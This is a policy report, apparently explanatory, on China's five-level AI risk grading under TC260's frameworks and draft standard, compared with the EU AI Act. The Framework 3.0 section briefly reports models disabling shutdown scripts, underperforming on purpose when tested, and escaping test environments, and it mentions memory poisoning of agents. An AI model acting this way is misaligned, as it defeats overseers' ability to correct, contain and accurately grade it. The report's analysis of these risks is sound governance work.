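# China's classification and grading (分类分级) approach to AI risk, and how it compares with the EU AI Act

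## Classification and grading in Chinese regulation before September 2024

Classification and grading (分类分级, *fenlei fenji*) is a method Chinese regulators use to decide how closely to watch something. They sort the things they supervise by kind (classification, 分类) and grade them by how serious their risks are (grading, 分级). Officials developed the method for computer systems and data, then brought it into rules on algorithms in 2022. Since September 2024, a series of national documents on AI risk has turned it into a five-level scale that in some ways resembles the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act.

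Classification and grading work much like a fire inspector's approach to buildings. The inspector first sorts buildings by use (schools, flats, warehouses), because a school needs wide exits and a warehouse needs safe storage, then grades each one by how bad a fire there would be. A warehouse full of paint and one full of bricks belong to the same class, but the inspector visits the paint warehouse every few months and the brick warehouse hardly ever. The inspector needs both steps because the classes alone wouldn't distinguish the two warehouses, and the grades alone would show that the paint warehouse and the school are both dangerous but not what to check in either.

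The Chinese documents grade *anquan* (安全), a word that covers both "safety" and "security", so two English translations of the same text may use different words for it.

### Who makes the rules, and how far they bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It usually issues AI rules jointly with ministries such as those for industry and public security. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, provides the technical detail.

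Laws have the most force, and only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can pass them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. The CAC and the ministries issue departmental rules (部门规章), which rank lower still. Nearly all of China's AI rules are departmental rules. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (中国人工智能监管法规全景解析), by the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), describes them as a set of rules for particular uses of AI, based on three general laws, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

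All of these bind companies, but the penalties differ widely. The 2022 rules on algorithms carry fines of at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. A serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring a fine of 50 million yuan or five percent of a year's turnover, according to China Briefing (2026), a publication for foreign investors.

Most national standards are marked GB/T, for "recommended", and companies can ignore them without breaking the law. But regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws, China Briefing reports. TC260 also publishes technical documents and frameworks that are not formal standards. One of them, from February 2024, set out basic security requirements for generative AI services. *Clarifying the Logic of Algorithm Security (Impact) Assessment* (厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平), by the governance scholar Jia, points out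 that the document was not mandatory and that its effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside testers used it. The document was nonetheless the first national text to set out what an AI security assessment should examine: the training data, the model and the provider's safeguards.

TC260 later turned those requirements into a full national standard. Even then, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, called it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts were, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese AI companies. A voluntary standard probably has the most effect where a regulator can attach it to an existing binding duty, such as the duty to pass a security assessment.

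### Five levels for computer systems, three grades for data

Classification and grading is much older than AI policy. In 1994 the State Council ordered graded protection for computer systems, and in 2017 the Cybersecurity Law required network operators in general to follow the cybersecurity protection scheme (等级保护), often called the Multi-Level Protection Scheme in English. The Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, runs the scheme.

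The operator of a system makes the first assessment, using a recommended standard that TC260 last revised in 2020. The operator imagines that the system has failed or that an attacker has broken in, and works out whose interests would suffer. The standard distinguishes the interests of individuals and organisations, social order and the public interest, and national security. The operator then judges whether the harm would be ordinary, serious or especially serious. The two answers together give the level:

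| Whose interests would suffer | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The operator uses the table twice, once for the information in the system and once for the service it provides, and keeps the higher level. Suppose a large hospital is grading its appointment system. A leak of the records would seriously harm patients, which gives level 2. A long outage would seriously disrupt care across the city, which counts as harm to social order and gives level 3. The hospital therefore grades the system at level 3.

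For systems at level 2 or above, outside experts and the authority in charge of the sector review the grade, and the operator files it with the police. The duties grow with the level. Under the scheme's 2007 administrative measures, a level 3 system needs a security test at least once a year, and a level 4 system needs one at least every six months.

The table has the operator grade a system by how much harm its failure would cause, regardless of how likely that failure is. Harm to individuals alone, however grave, never puts a system above level 2, while any harm to national security puts it at level 3 or higher.

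The Data Security Law of 2021 applied the same approach to data. Under Article 21, the state grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if it were tampered with, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. "Core data" bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests, and gets the strictest protection. Ministries and regions specify what counts as "important data" in catalogues. Companies that handle important data must name a person responsible for its security and send regular risk assessments to the authorities. A TC260 standard of March 2024 formalised a three-grade scale in which all other data is "general data".

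Under the 2024 standard, a company classifies its data first by industry and then by business purpose, before grading it. Here too, data gets the lowest grade if any harm would be limited to individuals or single organisations, though a leak affecting very many people may also count as harm to the public interest.

### From algorithms to generative AI

The CAC and three other bodies brought classification and grading into AI regulation with their rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Stanford University's DigiChina project translated the rules as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 2 classifies the algorithms into those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions, so the rules cover more than recommendation.

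Grading comes in Article 23, under which the CAC and the other departments are to set up a "graded and categorized" system for managing the companies that provide these services. They must take into account:

- whether the service can shape public opinion or mobilise the public (舆论属性或者社会动员能力);
- the categories of content it carries;
- how many users it has;
- how important the data it handles is;
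- how far it interferes with what users do.

The fourth factor returns to the grading of data. But Article 23 has no equivalent of the protection scheme's table. It sets no levels or thresholds, and it gives no way to weigh a service with few users and very sensitive data against one with many users and less sensitive data.

After the arrival of ChatGPT, seven government bodies issued the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法, 2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. Article 3 commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) supervision through classification and grading, but gives no details. Article 16 requires the responsible national departments to write classified and graded supervision rules or guidelines that fit the technology and its uses in different sectors. It sets no deadline, names no levels and, unlike the 2022 algorithm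 rules, lists no factors. No general set of such rules had appeared by September 2024, when TC260 published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

The measures draw one clear distinction: they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The CAC's draft of April 2023 had not spelled out this exemption. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) write in *Balance and Development* (平衡与发展) that the change greatly lightened the burden on model research and relieved many companies that wanted the technology only for their own staff.

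### The divide that operated in practice

While the general grading system remained unwritten, regulators relied mainly on one of the five factors, whether a service can shape public opinion or mobilise the public. Under Articles 24 and 27 of the algorithm rules, only providers of such services must file them with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. Rules of January 2023 on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made text, voices, images and video, extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind such services. Xie and Zhao (2023) explain in *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment for Generative AI Services* (生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析) that Article 17 of the generative AI measures then adopted the same test, and they call filing and assessment the core regulatory requirement for generative AI products.

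The test comes from rules on internet platforms that the CAC and the police issued in 2018. Those rules cover a great many consumer products, including forums, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to a particular action.

Filing (备案) is a light procedure on paper. A provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching an algorithm service. If the submission is complete, the regulator has thirty working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. Article 25 does not let the regulator refuse a complete application because the algorithm is too risky. Scholars disagree about the legal nature of filing. Liu (2025), in *The Dilemmas of the Filing Duty of Algorithm Recommendation Providers*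 (算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善), finds that this dispute is serious enough to hold back the system and that the rules leave unclear how much a provider must disclose.

A company without the required permits can lose its market even without a fine, because an intermediary such as an app store can enforce the requirement. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Xie and Zhao quote the operator's explanation that the apps lacked the permits required to operate in China.

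The CAC's latest figures, in its *Notice on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告, 2026), show that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed registration (登记), a separate track at the CAC's local offices for products that only call a model someone else has already filed. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to official figures reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). China Briefing counts more than 6,000 filings of algorithms of all kinds under the various sets of rules.

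Registration is a modest form of grading, since a company that builds on an already filed model deals with a local office instead of going through national filing. But the numbers of filings and registrations don't measure how many dangerous systems China has. Whether a service must file or register depends on its influence on the public, which is a poor proxy for other kinds of harm. A public chatbot that writes poetry will probably have to file, but a model that helps engineers run a chemical plant will not if only they can use it, even though its mistakes could kill people. Other laws, such as those on industrial safety, may well cover the plant, but the AI rules of 2022 and 2023 offered no common scale for comparing the two systems.

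### A binding alternative, and the law that has not come

In August 2023, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, proposed a model AI law, available in English from DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It would have created a National AI Office and a "negative list" of AI products and services. Those on the list would have required a permit, and all others only a filing.

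Under Article 24, a developer would have needed the permit before starting research and development, which the CAC's measures had just exempted. The applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need qualified staff, a quality management system, an ethics review system, emergency plans and a security assessment report. The regulator would check the papers within ten working days and decide within 45 days, with a possible extension of ten. If an upgrade or a new group of users changed the risk, the company would have to apply again. After major or repeated security incidents, the regulator could suspend the permit and, if the company did not fix the problems, revoke it.

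Products off the list would have faced lighter duties, but those duties would have covered more products than the existing rules do. The model law has no public-opinion test, so the software in the chemical plant would also have needed a filing. Every developer and provider would have had to run security tests before release.

Article 23 leaves the regulator to write the list. The regulator would weigh the importance of AI in economic and social development against the potential harm to national security, the public interest, individuals, organisations and the economic order if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained the system. This is nearly the same as the test for grading data in the Data Security Law. It suits AI less well than data, because a database is dangerous mainly when the wrong people obtain it, while an AI system can do harm even when it works exactly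 as its owner intends.

The legislature never took up the scholars' text, and China still has no general AI law. The State Council had listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but it dropped off the 2025 agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules, according to China Briefing. It returned in May 2026, when the State Council promised in its plan for the year to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee's plan listed the subject among projects still being researched and drafted, for review if circumstances allow. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would accelerate a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin's *China Will Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法, 2026) reported the next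 day that China did not yet have a unified national law.

An AI law does not look imminent either. The Standing Committee's leaders met on 4 November to decide which texts to put before its members. Legal Daily's report on the meeting lists bills on water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption, and an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI bill (十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议, 2026).

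Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the academy that produced the model law, argues in a Legal Daily interview that AI uses differ so much between industries that a single statute written too early would contain only empty principles (*China Proposes Faster Legislation for the Healthy Development of AI*, 我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议, 2026). Zhi would rather let sector rules, court cases and local experiments accumulate first, but also wants algorithm filing and security assessment moved, when the time is right, from departmental rules into higher-ranking legislation.

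## From a principle to a five-level scale, 2024 to 2026

By the summer of 2024, Chinese regulators had twice promised graded supervision of AI without naming any grades. TC260 worked out the grades over the next two years in three editions of a framework and one draft national standard, none of which is binding.

### Framework 1.0: grading without grades

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. Most of it pairs AI risks with countermeasures, and only the three sentences of section 5.1 cover grading.

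Framework 1.0 begins that section by saying that the authorities should classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and test them according to their risk level. A program that recommends drug doses, for example, has the same function wherever it runs, but in a hospital a doctor checks each dose, while a patient using it on a phone at home may take the pills without any check. The home version therefore deserves a higher grade and harder tests.

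Section 5.1 then sets special requirements for particular AI users and settings to prevent abuse. For example, a hospital might have to train its staff before using the dosing program. Under section 6.3, government departments, critical infrastructure operators and other users whose work affects public safety or health should assess and grade the risks themselves, so the hospital would do some of the grading too.

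The section ends by recommending that the authorities register AI systems that either have "computing and reasoning capacities [that] have reached a certain threshold" or are used in specific industries and sectors. It says the authorities should also require these systems to have safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. Registration would cover some systems that the CAC's existing filing duty does not, because that duty depends on a service's influence over the public. The model that helps engineers run a chemical plant does not have to be filed, but it would have to be registered if the authorities chose the chemical industry as one of the sectors.

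However, TC260 didn't name the sectors or give a figure for the threshold. It is also unclear what the figure would measure, because "computing capacity" could mean the computation used to train a model or to run it, and researchers have no agreed unit for reasoning. Section 5.1 mentions risk levels but doesn't give their number or the boundaries between them. A company reading Framework 1.0 in September 2024 could not have worked out its product's grade or whether the product would have to register.

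Framework 1.0 also classifies risks into two families. Inherent risks come from the technology's models and algorithms, its data, and its systems. Application risks come from its use, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Some commentary wrongly says this edition has three families. Commentators may have confused the families with the three types of inherent risk, which SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists in its note on TC260's standards plan of early 2025. Or they may have attributed the next edition's third family to this one.

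### Framework 2.0: three factors and five levels

TC260 supplied the levels a year later. It released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, together with China's computer emergency response centre. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives the English names of the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Three factors decide the level:

- the application scenario, meaning where people use the system and what for;
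- the level of intelligence, meaning how capable and autonomous the system is;
- the scale of application, meaning how widely people use it.

The dosing program's scenario is already serious because it is medical. If the program controls the drip itself instead of just suggesting doses, it also scores higher on intelligence. If it then spreads from one ward to a thousand hospitals, a single systematic error could reach patients nationwide before anyone noticed the pattern.

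The factors don't produce a level by themselves. Somebody has to decide whether a highly autonomous system in one hospital is riskier than a simple one on a hundred million phones. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Sheehan and Singer (2025) report that the drafters want sector regulators to adopt the scheme and adapt it to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

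That judgement seems fair. Health officials know far more than TC260 about the harm a wrong dose can do, which is a good reason to leave the details to them. But if each ministry sets its own boundaries, "major" risk may mean very different things in a bank and a hospital, which would make a shared scale much less useful.

Framework 2.0 also added a third family of risks, derivative risks, which covers AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy demand. This makes the scale harder to apply. No single application causes mass unemployment, so it's hard to see what level a company should give its own product for that risk.

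The new edition also covered catastrophic risks in more depth, including AI's possible use in making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in all and ask how the Communist Party ranks them, given that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control political content. An official applying a single scale would eventually have to decide whether a chatbot that discusses a banned political subject belongs above or below one that gives instructions for growing a pathogen.

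### The draft grading standard

Ten days after publishing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading. The draft came out on 15 July 2026. It is for developers and operators of AI applications, who would do the classifying and grading themselves.

According to China Briefing, they would begin by classifying the application in three ways:

- by scenario, such as finance, healthcare or education;
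- by task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously;
- by capability, including how autonomous the system is.

The answers show which types of risk the company needs to examine. An appendix lists risks in five domains: computer systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The dosing program supports healthcare decisions, so its developer would probably look at leaks of patient records, false information and, above all, physical harm.

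Next, the company estimates how likely the risks are and how severe the harm would be, and uses both to choose one of five levels. China Briefing translates the levels as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. These are almost certainly the five levels of Framework 2.0, translated differently.

An application's overall level is that of its most serious risk. If the dosing program poses a low risk of leaking records but a major risk of poisoning patients, the whole program is graded as major.

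The draft's levels match those of Framework 2.0, but its method for assigning them is different. In Framework 2.0, scenario and capability helped determine the level. In the draft, they help the company identify risks, and the level depends on likelihood and severity. Scale of use is not one of the three ways to classify an application, but it would presumably still count towards severity, because an error in a popular product harms more people.

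Unlike the older protection scheme for computer systems, the draft uses likelihood to help set the risk level. That makes sense for familiar dangers such as data leaks, because a company can check how often they have happened. But there are few past cases of dangers like losing control of an autonomous system, so an optimistic developer could lower the level by calling them improbable.

The strictest-result rule stops companies from averaging one grave danger with a dozen harmless features to get a lower level. But it also gives an application with twenty moderate risks the same level as an application with one. And because listing another risk can raise the level but never lower it, a company has a reason to leave some out. The appendix should help, because a regulator can compare the company's list with the standard one.

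The deadline for comments on the draft is unclear. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, both give 13 September 2027, but the year seems likely to be a mistake. Consultations on Chinese national standards usually last about sixty days, and sixty days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026. China Briefing instead takes the unusual fourteen months as a sign that TC260 expects a great deal of input from industry. If 2026 is right, the consultation has closed and TC260 may already be revising the text. Anyone who still hopes to comment can check the date in TC260's own notice.

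### Framework 3.0: agents, robots and loss of control

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布, 2026) reports that the new framework keeps the basic plan of the earlier editions: classify the risks, then set out technical countermeasures and broader governance measures.

Section 1.2 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also keeps scenario, level of intelligence and scale as the three grading factors, and calls for regulators and companies to match their measures to the grade. The section doesn't mention the draft standard's likelihood and severity, but the two methods can fit together. Scenario and scale largely determine how much harm a failure can do, and autonomy makes it more likely that nobody steps in to prevent the harm. The grading principles are in Appendix 1, which is the better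 source for the scale's current wording because accounts of Framework 2.0 may be out of date.

A state television report, republished by China National Radio as *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面, 2026), says the framework puts more emphasis than before on grading and on matching measures to the level of risk. However, the framework's appendix on grading is only three pages long in Chinese, compared with nine for the appendix on managing the risks of agents.

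Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running programs or using online services. Framework 3.0 gives them their own category, with risks from their permissions, planning, tools and memory. If the dosing program became an agent that also ordered drugs for the hospital, an attacker could steal its login and place orders in its name. The attacker could also plant a false entry in its memory so that it ordered the wrong drug for weeks.

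Embodied AI, meaning robots and other AI-controlled machines, also has a category. A bright light or a deliberate signal can mislead a robot's sensors, and a wrong decision can injure people. TC260 also warns of failures that spread through a group, such as when one faulty machine in an automated warehouse sets off a chain of accidents. A company that grades each robot separately could miss this danger.

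Regulatory sandboxes, which have their own section, let companies try out new technology under supervision, with some room for mistakes. They could also help with grading, because a regulator who watches systems fail in a sandbox learns how often they fail, and companies need this information to estimate likelihood.

Loss of control appeared in Framework 1.0 as the last of the ethical risks, under a heading about the future. Framework 2.0 proposed circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Framework 3.0 treats part of the problem as a flaw in existing models. It cites industry reports of models disabling shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately doing worse when they recognised a test, and breaking out of a test environment and attacking real systems. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may fail to foresee or control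 where this leads.

Such behaviour also undermines grading. If a model hides its abilities during a test, it may get too low a level, and the company will then apply weaker safeguards than the model needs.

### What would make a level binding

The framework is only guidance, and the grading standard, once final, will probably be a recommended one. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, argues that such guidance still has force. In a television interview republished by Hangzhou.com.cn as *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！, 2026), Wen calls the framework a yardstick regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. Wen also expects customers to trust companies that follow it more.

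During a security assessment, for example, an official can ask a provider why it ignored the serious risks on TC260's list, but cannot penalise it merely because its application is at the "major" level or because it never graded the application. In a longer version of the interview on 华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language news site, Wen says that safety measures should get stricter as risk rises, but no binding rule yet ties such measures to the five levels.

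Chinese regulators can turn guidance into standards quickly. In section 5.2 of Framework 1.0, right after the passage on grading, TC260 called for rules on labelling AI-generated content, and labelling standards were in force a year later. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. The grading standard, however, is still a draft after two years. One reason may be that an inspector can see at once whether a video carries a label, but has to investigate whether a company chose the right level.

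China isn't yet well equipped for such investigations. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. Li Yangchun, of one of the institutes that drafted Framework 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Until those tests exist, the outside bodies will have to rely heavily on what companies tell them. Companies also have a motive to grade themselves low, because the upper levels may one day bring tougher filing, assessment or licensing requirements, according to China Briefing.

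Customers may enforce the levels before regulators do. China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises and regulated sectors to write the standard into their tenders. A software firm selling to a state bank would then have to grade its product even though no law required it.

TC260 is filling in the details. It issued a practice guide on the general principles of AI application security in January 2026 and a companion guide on ethics in May. On 18 July, members of its AI working group voted on whether to release six guidance documents for public comment, according to *Six AI Security Standards Will Soon Open for Comment* (重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见), a post by the news digest account 每日新闻摘录 (2026). The documents cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. China Briefing reports that TC260 was still looking for organisations to help draft documents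 for finance, healthcare and broadcasting that month, so the texts may still change considerably. They will be guidance, which ranks below even a recommended standard.

In education, the gap is still wide. Guo and Feng (2026), in *Towards Agile Governance* (迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系), write that the management of AI in schools lacks standards and supervision. They want different risk thresholds and entry requirements for different uses. They cite as a legal basis a rule, in force since March 2026, that forbids providers of recommendation algorithms and generative AI from pushing content to minors that may harm their health. The rule is binding, but it classifies online content, so a school could not use it to grade a tutoring program.

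The most definite plan for a new duty is a mandatory national standard for agents, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求). China's standards administration approved work on it in July 2026. It will apply to agents that companies offer to the public, and People's Posts and Telecommunications News (人民邮电报, 2026) reports that it will give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. The duty would apply to a type of product, and the announced plan does not mention the five levels, so classification may become binding well before grading does.

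## How the Chinese scale compares with the EU AI Act

The European Union also tries to match oversight to risk, but it wrote its categories into a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Guides to the Act usually describe four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

### The tiers of the AI Act

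Article 5 bans some uses of AI. The original eight bans include those on social scoring (treating people badly because of a score for their behaviour or character), manipulation that causes significant harm, and most systems that read the emotions of workers or pupils. In 2026 the EU added bans on systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a guide on the site euaiact.com.

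High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet detailed requirements. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo a third-party assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I. These laws cover products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system that stops lift doors from closing on people would count as a safety component, but one that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

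A system is also high-risk if its intended use appears in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists specific uses within each area. Under employment, for example, it includes systems that filter job applications or allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour.

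Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents. The provider must write down its reasons, show them to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

Below the high-risk tier, Article 50 sets transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark AI-generated content. The Act places almost no duties on other systems, although companies must still help their staff understand AI.

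The rules for general-purpose models depend on a model's capabilities, however it is eventually used. All providers must document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The current official text of the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it can change the threshold as technology changes. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

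### A timetable that moved

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The main dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: the original eight bans.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: transparency duties and national enforcement powers.
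- 2 December 2026: the two new bans, and the end of a grace period for marking content from older AI generators.
- 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I.

High-risk systems already on the market before the duties begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

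EU legislators said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The digital rights group EDRi argues in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Commission should have funded guidance and enforcement instead of reopening the law. National enforcement is also uneven. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only once a member state has set up its authority.

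### The two systems side by side

| | EU AI Act | Chinese five-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| What is sorted | AI systems by intended use; general-purpose models separately | AI applications |
| Levels | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties, everything else | Low, moderate, considerable, major, extremely serious |
| Method | Legal lists, with a narrow exemption | Estimates of likelihood and severity |
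| Who applies it first | The provider | The developer or operator |
| Harms that count | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Harm to computer systems, information, the physical world, cognition and ethics |
| What a level brings | A ban, detailed requirements or disclosure | No legal duty so far |
| Who enforces it | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | Nobody yet; the CAC and ministries enforce other AI rules |

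The Chinese column combines the levels of Framework 2.0 with the method of the draft grading standard. The levels don't correspond to EU tiers, and China Briefing warns companies not to assume that they do.

Both systems leave the initial risk classification to the company. A European provider checks whether its product's intended use is on a list, while a Chinese developer would estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but EU legislators made that estimate once for each kind of use. A provider of recruitment software therefore can't avoid the high-risk tier by arguing that its product rarely makes mistakes.

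Human oversight therefore has a different effect under the two approaches. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI*, human involvement does not affect whether an AI system is high-risk. Oversight is one of the duties that a high-risk system must meet. Under the Chinese draft, a person who checks every output could make harm less likely and so lower the system's risk level. China Briefing advises companies to design their human oversight around the level they want. The Chinese approach rewards a useful safeguard, but it also rewards companies for claiming that an employee who approves everything is a real check.

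The systems are closer in how they treat a product with several functions. The Chinese draft grades the product by its most serious risk. Osborne Clarke explains in an article on health AI that, under the EU's draft guidelines, one module with an Annex III use can make an entire combined system high-risk.

As far as TC260's framework and China Briefing's account of the draft show, none of the five Chinese levels carries a ban, so even an application with "extremely serious" risk would be legal unless another rule forbade it. China's bans come from rules on content and conduct that apply at every level. For instance, Xie, Ren and Zhou note that the 2022 algorithm rules forbid companies to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits.

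### An emergency-triage tool

Suppose a hospital uses software that suggests which arriving patients should see a doctor first, based on their symptoms and vital signs. A nurse confirms each suggestion.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", so the tool is high-risk, and the nurse's involvement does not change that. The developer would need to manage risks throughout the tool's life, check its training data, keep technical records, and design it so that staff can understand and overrule it. The hospital would have to supervise the tool and keep its logs. If the tool is also a medical device that needs outside assessment, the developer follows the procedure in medical device law, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

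In China, the developer would classify the triage tool as healthcare by scenario and decision support by task, then list its risks. These include leaked records, worse rankings for some groups of patients and, most seriously, mistaking a heart attack for indigestion, which could kill the patient. The developer might therefore grade the tool as "major", or as "considerable" if evidence showed that nurses caught nearly all such errors. These grades are illustrative, as TC260 hasn't published a level for triage.

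Neither tier creates duties for the tool today. The EU's duties start in December 2027, and a private hospital could keep using a tool that reached the market before then without meeting them, as long as the tool's design didn't change much. In China, the level has no legal force, and the CAC's generative AI rules exempt tools that only a hospital's own staff use. For now, the binding safeguards in both places come mostly from medical and data law.

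### A companion chatbot

Suppose a company offers an app in which millions of people talk to an AI friend or partner. Some use it for hours a day, and some are teenagers.

Companionship isn't in Annex III, so the EU will normally require little more of a text-only companion app than telling users that they are talking to a machine and marking generated content. Annex III does include emotion recognition, but the Act defines that as reading emotions from biometric data, so judging a user's mood from their voice would probably make an app high-risk, but judging it from their messages would not.

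The app could still break a ban if it manipulated users in a way that caused significant harm, or if it let them make sexual images of real people without adequate safeguards. The number of users doesn't change the app's tier, but it can affect who supervises it, because the AI Office takes over from national authorities if the app is part of a very large online platform. The Office is also generally in charge if the same company made both the app and the model behind it.

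China regulates such apps directly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which the CAC and four other departments issued on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*), the same day TC260 released the draft grading standard. Unlike that draft, the measures are binding.

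China's rules on AI companions cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). The scope in the CAC's December 2025 draft did not include the word "continuing", so the final text is less likely to cover ordinary assistants that merely sound friendly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

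The December draft would also have required a security assessment once a service had one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

The measures apply to the chatbot because of the kind of service it is, whatever its level. If the company also used the draft grading standard, it would have to consider emotional dependence, false information and harm to minors. Again as an illustration, the company might well choose "major", since a small chance of serious harm to each user adds up across millions of people.

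The EU AI Act ranks the triage tool well above the text-only companion in risk, while the Chinese scale might rate them equally. China's binding AI rules are much stricter on the companion.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interactive Services* (人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现), argue that the Chinese measures identify vulnerable users by too narrow a standard. They want regulators to consider a user's mental state and to require risk tests in advance. Their criticism is strong, because a healthy 70-year-old may need less protection than a 35-year-old having a breakdown.

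### Which harms count

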